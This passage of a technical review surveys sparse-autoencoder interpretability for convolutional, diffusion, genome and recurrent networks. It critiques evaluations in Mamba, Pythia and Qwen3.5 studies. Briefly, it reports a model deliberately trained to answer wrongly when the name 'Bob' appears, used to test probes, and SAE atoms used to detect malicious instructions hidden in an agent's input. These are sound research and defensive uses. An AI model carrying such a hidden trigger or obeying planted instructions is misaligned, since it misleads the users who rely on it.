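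The decoder, however, still works at one position at a time, so an edge that covers two positions needs two atoms. This is therefore not a convolutional dictionary in the sense of sparse coding theory.

Zhou and colleagues used the atoms mainly to compare methods for visualizing what activates them. For each of 100 random atoms, their method generated realistic images that strongly activated the atom. Human raters gave these images 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they showed a common meaning, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two earlier methods. These ratings measure the quality of the images rather than the encoder. A direct test of the encoder would train versions with 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 windows on the same layer and compare their errors and the effects of deleting their atoms.

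### Image generators

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, using the same network at each step. In the Stable Diffusion models discussed here, that network is a U-Net, which lowers and then restores the resolution of its feature maps. Because the U-Net combines convolutions with attention, results from it can't be attributed to convolution alone. Its repeated use also raises the question of whether one dictionary can work across both layers and denoising steps.

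In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) used one dictionary for four attention blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. They found that concepts moved during generation from the earliest block towards intermediate and later ones. Separate dictionaries for each block could not track this movement directly, because their atoms would not be matched across blocks.

They also suppressed atoms while the network generated images from prompts that had previously triggered a nudity detector. The number of flagged images fell from 139 to 1. This effect is much larger than any in the aircraft classifier, and it concerns the network's output. However, the count alone doesn't show that the atoms represent nudity specifically, since a large enough disturbance could also stop the detector from recognising a body. Suppressing other active atoms by the same amount, and checking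 how much the rest of the image changed, would test this.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead decomposes each position's whole history over the denoising steps, using 3,840 atoms with an average of about 50 active. Its baseline joins the activations from all the steps into one long vector, and most of its atoms are spread over the whole history. The proposed SAE is trained on what is left over at each transition between steps, and most of its atoms act mainly at one transition. The choice of input thus largely determines whether an atom describes something lasting or a change at one moment. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports that SAE atoms can steer the images a diffusion model produces.

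### A genome model

Dictionary learning has also been applied outside images, to Evo 2, a DNA model that reads a genome letter by letter and predicts the next letter. Evo 2 uses mostly convolutions of different lengths, with a few attention layers. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 32,768 atoms trained on one of the model's middle-to-late layers. The SAE decomposes the activation vector at each DNA letter.

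Some atoms matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes in biologists' annotations of known genomes, and others matched annotated structures in the proteins that genes encode. Another atom was active on viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune defences.

These matches show that the atoms carry biological information at a scale well beyond single letters. They don't show that Evo 2 uses the atoms to predict DNA. Testing that would require changing a coefficient and checking whether the predicted letters change accordingly. We also can't credit the result to convolution alone, because any vector after an attention layer may contain information from distant parts of the sequence.

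### Single channels and untrained networks

Channels are a serious alternative to atoms in a convolutional network because features may already line up with them. In Gorton's examples, several curve atoms closely match existing channels, so the SAE adds little there, but other channels respond to unrelated things and leave more room for improvement. Gorton shows the most similar channel beside each example atom but doesn't count how often the atom is better. Sharma's deletions had no channel baseline, and the twelve methods in Fel and colleagues' collage test did not include single channels.

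A fair comparison would draw atoms and channels at random from the same layer, have people describe both without knowing which is which, and then delete each one and compare the predicted and actual effects. The atoms might not do better than the channels, since even K-means clustering has outscored SAEs on convolutional activations.

Gorton, Bozoukov, Sharma, and Zhu and Luo also did not train the same SAE on a copy of the network with random weights as a control. This control matters most for early layers, where random kernels can also detect edges and colours. Atoms for landing gear seem less likely to come from random weights, but even an untrained ConvNeXt might yield an atom whose strongest examples all come from one aircraft, because photographs of Boeing 737s resemble one another and similar patches produce similar vectors in almost any network.

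## Features in a state that persists over time

In a recurrent network, an active atom may reflect recent input, much earlier input, or a mix of both.

### Unrolling a linear recurrence

The simplest recurrent networks are linear:

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

The matrix B turns the input uₜ into a write, and the matrix A determines what happens to the old state. If the state starts at zero, substituting the formula into itself gives

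sₜ = B uₜ + A B uₜ₋₁ + A² B uₜ₋₂ + A³ B uₜ₋₃ + …

The state is the sum of all past writes, each multiplied by A once for every step since its input arrived. The multipliers depend only on this lag, so the sum is a convolution in time with the kernel B, AB, A²B and so on. *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021) describes one layer as both a recurrence and a convolution. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) explains that the convolution makes training faster because it computes all the outputs at once, while a recurrence has to run one step at a time.

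*Symmetry in Time* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a network is equivariant in time, meaning that shifting its input in time shifts its states by the same amount. But its kernel reaches back to the start of the sequence, whereas a small image kernel covers only a few neighbouring positions. One input can therefore change every later state, in a way that depends on A.

### Features that fade

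Suppose A halves the state at every step. A feature with direction d and strength 1 adds d to the state when it occurs, and 0.5d is left one step later. The state would also be 0.5d if the feature instead occurred now with strength 0.5, so neither a dictionary nor the network's later steps can distinguish the two cases. An SAE's coefficient of 0.5 can be correct, but a label such as "the current word is weakly French" may still be wrong.

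The ambiguity disappears if the feature is always either absent or present at strength 1. A coefficient of 0.625 is then 0.5 + 0.125, so the feature occurred one step ago and three steps ago, but not now or two steps ago. The coefficient records a short history, which a researcher misses by checking only whether the atom is active. An L1 penalty also removes some of this history. With λ = 0.1, it lowers each coefficient by 0.05, so a feature that occurred only once, five or more steps ago, gets a coefficient of zero.

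### Features that turn

Now suppose A rotates a two-dimensional state by 90 degrees at every step. A feature that adds (1, 0) to the state when it occurs then has a different direction at each of four lags:

- now: (1, 0)
- one step ago: (0, 1)
- two steps ago: (−1, 0)
- three steps ago: (0, −1)

If a recurrent network writes a feature into its state as (1, 0) and rotates the state by 90 degrees at each step, the feature's contribution points in four different directions before it returns to (1, 0). An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs four atoms for this one feature, just as an SAE trained on flattened images needs a separate atom for an edge at each position. If the feature occurs both now and two steps ago, the two contributions cancel, and the state looks as if the feature had never occurred. A rotation of 10 degrees would produce 36 directions, which an SAE would probably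 cover with fewer than 36 atoms.

The atoms for one feature at different lags don't have to be learned separately. In a linear recurrence, the matrix A turns an atom d into Ad after one step and A²d after two, so d determines all its later versions. Erdogan and Lucic used a matrix in a similar way, to describe how rotating a picture changes its activation vector. They fitted that matrix, whereas A is already among the network's weights.

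A researcher who knows A can also avoid the problem by computing sₜ − A sₜ₋₁, which equals the write B uₜ. A dictionary trained on writes needs one atom per feature, whether A halves the state or rotates it. *WriteSAE* (2026) uses this approach for language models, some of which have matrix-shaped states. Searching for the writes without using A would be harder. In the halving network, one occurrence leaves a trail of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the same trail one step later. This overlap reduces the stripe theorem's guarantee to a single coefficient per stripe.

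Actual networks contain both kinds of behaviour. Shikder and colleagues analyse it using the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which A multiplies each of its modes (independent patterns of activity). A real eigenvalue can only make a mode shrink, grow or change sign, while a complex one also rotates it. Among the state-space models, which are networks built on linear recurrences, S4, LRU and Mamba-3 use complex eigenvalues. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use positive real ones, so their modes fade without rotating.

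In the Mamba models, however, A also depends on the input. A feature might keep 90% of its strength when the next token is "the" and 10% when it is a full stop. After two steps, anywhere from 81% to 1% of its strength could remain, so the lag no longer determines how strong it is. The order of the intervening tokens does not affect how much remains, because multiplying by 0.9 and then 0.1 gives the same result as the reverse. With general matrices the order does matter, just as turning a die forward and then left leaves it in a different position from turning it left and then forward. A feature's current direction could then depend on the order of all the tokens since it entered the state.

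### The onion code

In the halving network, a single number reflects both position in time and strength, as a side effect of forgetting. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks that use this arrangement as a memory. They trained GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more dimensions repeated nearly all of them.

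Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, or set of directions, in the network's state. They learned these subspaces from data, with the network's weights frozen. To test them, they let a network read two sequences, replaced the contents of one position's subspace in the first state with those from the second, and checked whether the network then repeated the first sequence with the intended token changed. This worked in the large networks but not in the small ones. Assigning a subspace to each pair of neighbouring tokens worked in medium-sized networks too, but still failed in the smallest.

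The explanation lay in the GRU's update gates, which control how much of each coordinate a new token overwrites. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates for different coordinates closed abruptly at different times, so each token ended up in its own part of the state. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually together, so a given token was written along the same direction at every position, but more weakly at later ones.

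A simplified model built by Csordás and colleagues shows how such a memory works. It multiplies each successive token by 0.4, so the sequence c, a, b produces the state

c + 0.4a + 0.16b

where each letter stands for that token's direction. The strongest direction is c, so the model outputs c first. The output returns to the model as its next input, and the model subtracts c from the state. Now a is strongest, and after that b. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. The factor of 0.4 is small enough that all the later tokens together never outweigh the current one, even if they are all the same.

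They tested the idea by editing the state of the trained GRUs. To replace a token, they subtracted the old token's direction from the new token's, multiplied the result by a learned scale for that position, and added it to the state. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
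| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Token direction scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time when the scale could not decay with position, so the decay is essential to it. However, the edit also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate these networks' gates, because the gates also close one after another and the edit can use a different decay for each coordinate. A successful edit therefore shows that a description predicts the network's behaviour, but another description may predict it equally well.

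### What an SAE would find in the onion

Csordás and colleagues did not train an SAE on these states, but their simplified model suggests that an SAE could learn one atom per token and give the sequence c, a, b the coefficients 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The reconstruction would be perfect, and each atom would have a sensible label, such as "the sequence contains c". But no atom would mean "c comes first", even though the network's output depends on that. Someone could see the order only if they already knew to compare the sizes of the coefficients.

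Interventions would be confusing too. The sequence c, a, c gives the atom for c a coefficient of 1.16, so deleting it removes both occurrences. In c, a, b, reducing the coefficient of c from 1 to 0.16 moves c to third place, where it competes with b, rather than making the network less certain about c.

An SAE could lose the later tokens completely and still have almost no reconstruction error. If nine different tokens have perpendicular directions, the first four account for more than 99.9% of the state's squared length, which leaves less than 0.1% for the other five. The real GRUs have a different decay in each coordinate, so the exact figures will differ.

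A more powerful read-out does not necessarily solve this. In the 64-dimensional networks, a linear read-out of the whole sequence was right 1% of the time, and a read-out with a hidden layer was right 4% of the time. A read-out that removed one token at a time, with a learned scale for each, reached 97%. This method resembles matching pursuit, but with matching pursuit someone would still have to interpret the coefficients as positions.

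### How general the onion code is

The onion code saves space, which matters in the small networks. With 30 tokens and nine positions, it needs only 30 directions, while a separate direction for each combination would take 270. But limited space alone did not produce it. When Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding the outputs back in, 64-dimensional networks still solved the task perfectly, and a linear read-out recovered the sequence 89% of the time. The onion code needs the feedback to determine which token to remove.

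The layered code also suits only tasks that retrieve items in order or in reverse. A network that has to answer questions about any part of a text would need to reach an item without first removing the layers before it. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on random tokens. They suspect that other gated networks could learn similar codes, and that large language models might too, since these models have many more features than dimensions.

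*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to real English words, using an LSTM (another gated recurrent network) that repeats them one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. For each phoneme, the researchers subtracted the previous state from the new one to isolate the change it caused. These changes became smaller later in the word, as the onion code predicts. But their direction also depended on position. The same phoneme caused changes in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

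They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's direction rotates as its strength decays, and compared edits based on it with edits based on the onion code. Edits meant to turn a real word into a made-up one succeeded 72% of the time with the spiral code and 63% with the onion code. In the opposite direction, the rates were 93% and 90%. Most of the spiral code's advantage came from the fourth position onward, where the decaying strengths had become hard to distinguish.

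The edits used no information about the surrounding phonemes, so the benefit of the rotation cannot come from context. The success rate did depend on the language, though. It rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues excluded made-up words with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words. The results come from one network of one size, trained on one language. If the spiral is common, an SAE will both need new atoms as a feature rotates and fail to detect the feature as it fades.

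### Training without an order

An SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each time step. Reordering the steps doesn't change the sum, so the SAE cannot learn from their order, even if the researcher never shuffles the data. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a statistical assumption that the codes at different times are independent samples from one distribution, with the same typical number of active atoms throughout.

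Language models' activation vectors do not behave this way. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grows with position in the text. Up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector lies in the space spanned by the vectors of the previous 500 tokens. Any 500 vectors would explain some of the variance by chance, but the correlations also changed with position, unlike in artificial data with a constant structure.

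An SAE can still be useful for sequences despite the assumption. If a feature persists and the encoder is good, its atom will stay active even if nothing enforces this. The order matters more when several codes fit a vector about equally well, since the preceding steps could help to choose between them. A fixed limit on active atoms causes another problem. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the vectors vary locally, an accurate SAE must sometimes use different atoms for neighbouring vectors. This matters particularly for recurrent states, which start empty and may hold more information as the sequence goes on.

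The L1 penalty also applies repeatedly to the same content. In the halving network, one occurrence of strength 1 adds a total penalty of λ(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2λ, although the network wrote it only once. If the state kept the feature unchanged for 100 steps, the total would be 100λ. With a dictionary of writes, the penalty would be λ in both cases.

### SAEs with a sense of time

Several recent SAEs build in assumptions about time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of the atoms for lasting content such as the topic. An extra loss encourages similar coefficients for these atoms on adjacent tokens and different ones in unrelated texts. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a standard SAE, and its codes made it easier to identify a text's topic. The reserved atoms also varied more smoothly, but because the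 loss favors smoothness, this doesn't show that the network's own features are smooth.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) objects that atoms for concepts often activate at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens. It trains SAEs on the average activation vector of a whole passage instead. The average captures what the passage is about but discards the order within it, which the onion code stores.

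Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier vectors and a new part, and require only the new part to be sparse. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed at event boundaries, while ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the words themselves. The method still assumes that the new parts are independent over time, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

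The closest match to a fading recurrent state is the Persistent SAE, which Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, designed after finding that activation vectors often stay aligned with an atom for many tokens after it activates. Each atom j has its own memory hⱼ, which changes according to

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the sparse coefficient that the encoder computes at step t, and λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the L1 penalty's λ). The decoder multiplies each atom by its memory instead of its current coefficient. With λⱼ = 0.5, a single coefficient of 2 produces the trail 1, ½, ¼, …, so one active coefficient describes the whole trail that one occurrence leaves in the halving network. With λⱼ = 0.999, the largest value allowed, the memory takes about 690 steps to halve.

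After training, most atoms faded quickly and a few lasted. The reconstructions were about as accurate as those of standard SAEs, and the slow atoms tracked the subject of a text without any labels. Luo and colleagues also used the slow atoms to detect malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input. They gave transcripts of the agent's work to Gemma 2 2B and looked for signs of the instructions in Gemma's activations. The slow atoms still carried a signal hundreds of tokens later, after the signal in ordinary SAE codes had faded towards chance. Gemma's answer about whether there had been an attack also changed more when they added directions built from the slow atoms than when they added directions from ordinary SAEs. Because they edited Gemma and not the agent, these results don't show how the agent used the information.

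The Persistent SAE cannot represent rotation, because each atom passes on only its own memory. In the network that rotates by 90 degrees, it would still need four atoms, active one after another. Luo, Bhalla, Lubana and their colleagues tested only transformers, where a feature can last because attention keeps retrieving it. A linear recurrent network would allow a stricter test. Its weights determine how fast each direction fades, so researchers could compare the learned values of λⱼ with those rates.

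### Fixed points and trajectories

Researchers who study recurrent networks as dynamical systems look at how the state moves rather than what it contains at one moment. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, propose that the key to a trained network's computation lies in its fixed points, the states that stay where they are under a constant input. Near a fixed point, even a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly, so its eigenvalues show which disturbances die out, which grow and which rotate. The same analysis often works at slow points, where the state hardly moves. For a network that runs in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

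q(s) = ½ ‖F(s, u) − s‖²

where F is the network's update rule. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow one. Researchers start the search from many states that the network visits in normal use.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief pulse on one of three inputs set the corresponding bit to +1 or −1, and the network had to hold that value until another pulse changed it. They found 26 fixed points. Eight of these, one for each combination of bits, were attractors, which means that nearby states return to them. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from every direction except one, along which it moves away towards one attractor or another. As they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the new memory. The saddle therefore explains how strong a pulse has to be to change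 the bit.

In another network, which produced waves of 51 different frequencies, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. The eigenvalues at that point closely predicted the oscillation's frequency, even though the network's state never came near the point. A third network had to average the last two input pulses and stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. They replaced this network with a series of linear systems, one for each slow point, and reproduced most of its response to new pulses.

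Later work has applied the method to language. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports a line of approximate fixed points in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, with similar results across architectures and datasets. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* adds that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. SAEs trained on a single network often differ in their individual atoms, but this is not an even comparison because an arrangement of fixed points is a much coarser description than a list of directions. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to curved surfaces that attract the state and contain most of its motion.

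Lubana and colleagues describe a similar debate in neuroscience, where critics of sparse coding argued that the structure of activity across a whole population of neurons explains more than a list of independently active units. This criticism is persuasive for the three-bit network, because a dictionary might find an atom for each value of each bit but wouldn't explain why the state persists after a pulse ends or why a weak pulse doesn't change it.

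Dictionaries have an advantage over fixed points when a state holds many independent pieces of information. Storing three independent bits takes eight attractors, and storing 30 would take more than a billion. If each bit has its own direction, a dictionary can describe all these states with 60 atoms, two per bit. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether their fixed-point method would work on harder ones. Fixed points are also less informative when the important information is still fading from the state. In the halving network without input, the only fixed point is zero, whatever input came before.

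However, linearising that network around zero recovers A, which determines how every atom changes with lag, so researchers can use each approach to check the other. In a nonlinear network, they could linearise the update at the current state and predict how an atom's contribution will shrink or rotate over the next few steps. They could then add the atom to the state and compare how its contribution actually changes with the prediction.

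## Dictionaries for recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models with a state whose size doesn't grow with the length of the text. By 2024 they predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size, which raised the question of whether interpretability methods built for transformers would also work on them.

### Tools that transferred easily

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such methods in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* All three use the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have.

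- **Steering** adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The vector is the difference between the average activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data, the maximum was 0.2.
- **The tuned lens** trains one linear map per layer to turn that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.
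- **Probing** looks for information that the model has but doesn't reveal. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared, then trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. On hard "Bob" questions, one probe identified the correct answers with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.69 for BTLM (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

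They also steered the models through the recurrent state. In one example, they added a vector to RWKV's state once, just before the model answered, and the model told a story about dogs in French. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token, but a change to the state can persist without being repeated. Combining the two kinds of steering had only a slightly larger effect.

These results are encouraging for SAEs but don't test them. Each method starts from labelled examples or known outputs, whereas an SAE has to find thousands of directions without labels. An SAE also assumes that few of these directions are active at once, but a network can have a usable direction for French even if its activations are not sparse. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out methods that trace a network's internal mechanisms.

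### Matching atoms between Mamba and Pythia

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did train SAEs on a recurrent model. They compared Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer, training text and residual stream width. They trained an SAE with 24,576 atoms after every layer, which gave 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Then they ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia atom, found the Mamba atom in any layer whose coefficients correlated best with its own. For comparison, they repeated the search with two other sets of atoms:

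| Where they searched for matches to Pythia's atoms | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

The average was therefore only 0.02 lower between architectures than between seeds of the same model. The best matches were usually at the same relative depth, so an atom halfway through Pythia tended to match one halfway through Mamba. Single neurons hardly matched. The results for RWKV were similar but slightly lower.

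Mamba had a small advantage in the search because it had about 590,000 candidate atoms and the second Pythia only 295,000. The best match in a larger set tends to be better by chance. Several Pythia atoms could also match the same Mamba atom.

A bigger problem is that, as Wang and colleagues found, the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly atoms for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Atoms for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two atoms for an opening bracket will be active at the same positions in any two models that read the same text. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random transformers consist mostly of token atoms, so even an untrained Mamba might match many of Pythia's atoms. Wang and colleagues did not include this control.

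Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report an even closer match in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, where 99.98% of Mamba's atoms were "aligned" with a Pythia atom. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M, using one layer from the middle of each and 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. The Mamba dictionary had 12,288 atoms and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on which both atoms are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

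Pairs of atoms with an index above 0.35 counted as aligned, but every Mamba atom's best match scored between 0.234 and 0.412. If two atoms are equally common, an index of 0.412 means that each is active on only 58% of the tokens that activate the other. Unrelated atoms can also pass the threshold if they are active often enough. Two independent atoms that are each active on half of all tokens have an expected index of 0.33, which rises to 0.35 if each is active on 52%. Sparse atoms would score far lower by chance, but the paper doesn't report how often its atoms were active or how random pairs scored.

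The narrow range of scores is also suspicious, because a good match between two token atoms should have an index near 1. The range could be narrow because most Mamba atoms were active on nearly every token. Each would then have an index of about 0.4 with any Pythia atom active on 40% of tokens, whatever either atom represented.

Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba atom that responds to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while the closest Pythia atom responds only to the timestamps. They suggest that Mamba has to combine unrelated patterns because its memory is limited, but acknowledge that a smaller dictionary could have the same effect.

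Even a perfect match would show only that two atoms are active on the same tokens. Pythia's atom for French might affect its next-word predictions while the matching atom in Mamba has no effect on Mamba's. Deleting both atoms and comparing how the two models' predictions change would test this, but neither study did so.

### What the layer outputs leave out

Wang and colleagues intervened on whole states and inputs in Mamba rather than single atoms. They studied induction, in which a model that has read "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. They replaced parts of Mamba's computation with the corresponding parts from a text with a different B. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 points, far more than replacing it in any other layer.

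Information about B entered that state one token after B. Replacing layer 17's input to the state at that later token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at B had almost no effect. Mamba uses a short convolution to mix each token with the few before it before writing to the state, so a write can contain information about the previous token. Labelling an atom of such a write by the current token could therefore be a mistake.

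Dictionaries trained on layer outputs cannot show this kind of storage directly. A Mamba layer keeps its state inside the layer, reads from it at each token, and adds the result to the residual stream. If Mamba uses a name 200 tokens after it appears, the name has to stay in some layer's state until then, but the outputs in between need not contain it. An SAE trained on the outputs could therefore miss the name for most of that time. Both matching studies used the residual stream, where Mamba and Pythia have comparable vectors. Pythia is a transformer, so it has no recurrent state to compare.

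*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also trained SAEs on Mamba's hidden activations, but used them to get a compact summary rather than a large dictionary of features.

### Writes in the shape of a matrix

The state itself is awkward for an ordinary SAE. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design used in some layers of the Qwen3.5 language models, each head (one of a layer's parallel memories) has a state of 128 by 128 numbers. An SAE can treat this matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers, but each atom the SAE learns may then combine many writes to the state.

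Each token writes to the state by producing a key k and a value v and adding their outer product, kvᵀ. If the state starts empty, a token with k = (1, 0) and v = (3, 4) gives it the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). If the next token has the key (0, 1) and the value (5, 0), the rows become (3, 4) and (5, 0), assuming nothing fades. A later token reads a weighted sum of the rows, using its query as the weights. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 4), and (0, 1) returns (5, 0).

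The full update rule is

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The forget gate αₜ makes the old state fade, and βₜ sets the strength of the write. The term in brackets first erases some of what the state holds under the new token's key. If αₜ and βₜ are both 1, a third token with key (1, 0) and value (0, 2) would replace the first row of the state with (0, 2) and leave the second unchanged.

All the rows of an outer product are multiples of one vector, so the matrix has rank 1. In *WriteSAE*, Young made every atom an outer product too. An atom then takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384 and can stand in for a single write. The SAE still learns its atoms from whole states, not from separate writes, so its training objective doesn't require an atom to match a write the model actually makes. The SAE also has no built-in way to distinguish a faded old write from a weak recent one, the ambiguity behind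 the onion code.

### The replacement test

Young trained these SAEs on Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 2,048 atoms per head and 32 active at a time. On the head studied most closely, only 316 atoms were ever active on the validation data. In the main test, Young chose a token on which the SAE was active and selected the atom with the largest coefficient. Young then ran the model with that atom in place of the model's write, with the write deleted, and with a random atom at the same coefficient. All three runs kept the erasing step.

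The score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's final predictions move from the originals. The divergence would be 2.07 if, for example, the model became certain of a token it had originally given a 13% probability. The table shows the median for one head in each of three layers.

| Layer | Atom | Write deleted | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
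| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

Replacing a write with an atom did less damage than deleting it at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The rate was 83 to 93% across the 15 heads of layer 9 that had active atoms, so the result did not depend on picking a favorable head. In Mamba-2, whose writes have a different form, replacement with atoms adapted to that form did less damage than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

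The same method failed on several other models. The next table includes a comparison with a flat SAE, which treats the state as an ordinary list of numbers. Young reduced the flat SAE's reconstruction of the whole state to its strongest rank-1 component and scaled that to the size of the write. This comparison used a separate set of positions, so its figures for WriteSAE differ from those of the main test.

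| Model | Main test: atom beats deletion | Comparison: WriteSAE / flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% | 91.25% / 91.36% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 88.1% | 82.85% / 76.30% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% | – |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B (no forget gate) | 48.3% | – |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | – | 45.3% / 47.8% |

A replacement no better than deletion would win about half the time, so the last three results are at or below chance. The paper's conclusion that atoms also beat deletion on RWKV-7 conflicts with its own figure. The 4B model's SAE even had a lower reconstruction error than the smaller model's. Young infers that learning to reconstruct a state and learning to replace a write become separate goals in larger models, and proposes training directly on the directions of the writes.

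The DeltaNet result is the most surprising, because a few of its atoms matched the model's writes with a median cosine of 0.997. DeltaNet has no forget gate, so its state keeps accumulating old writes, and removing one hardly changes the predictions. The atoms may still be right, but this test can't confirm it.

Individual atoms were also unstable. Fewer than 1% had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in a run with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found far more shared atoms in transformers, but they used a looser threshold, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The number of atoms that resembled writes was much more consistent between runs.

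### Is beating deletion a demanding test?

An atom can outperform deletion without closely resembling the write. The atoms that Young classed as resembling writes had an average cosine of 0.26 with the write. With the best possible coefficient, an atom with that cosine restores only 7% of the write's squared length. That still brings the state closer to the original than deletion does, so the atom could outperform deletion at every position with 93% of the squared length missing.

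An atom's resemblance to the write mattered little. In a larger sample, atoms with a negative median cosine to the write beat deletion at 91.5% of positions, and those with a cosine of at least 0.3 did so at 92.7%. An atom that points away from the write moves the state further from the original than deletion does, so if it still improves the predictions, it must help in some way other than by imitating the write.

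The flat SAE's replacement is the strongest direction in the accumulated memory, which may have little to do with the current token, yet it did as well as WriteSAE on Gated DeltaNet. This suggests that adding more of what the memory already contains may be enough to beat deletion. Young argues that forgetting leaves one component dominant in this state, so both SAEs find it. That would explain the tie, but it would also mean that a high score need not reflect a single atom's content.

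Counting wins also does not show how much damage remains. In layer 1, the median divergence with the atom in place was still 73% of the median after deletion. In a separate analysis of layer 9, the model's top prediction changed at about 40% of positions with the atom and at 63 to 70% after deletion. The size of the effects is also uncertain, because the paper reports median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for a few example atoms, hundreds of times smaller than those in the main test, and does not explain the difference.

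The random atom is a useful control because it usually did more damage than deletion, which shows the direction of the replacement matters. Harder controls would be the head's average write, the write from the previous token, or the strongest direction in the current state. An atom that did less damage than all of these would have to contain information specific to the write it replaced.

Young also derived a formula for how a small change to the state affects the score of each possible next token. It multiplies three factors: how much of the change remains after the forget gates, how well its key matches the later query, and how well its value matches the token's output vector. The formula explained 98% of the variance in the measured effects. According to the main text, it has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix Young describes fitting a scale factor for each combination of text,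 atom and token, which makes a close fit much easier. In a test of edits at a single position, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16.

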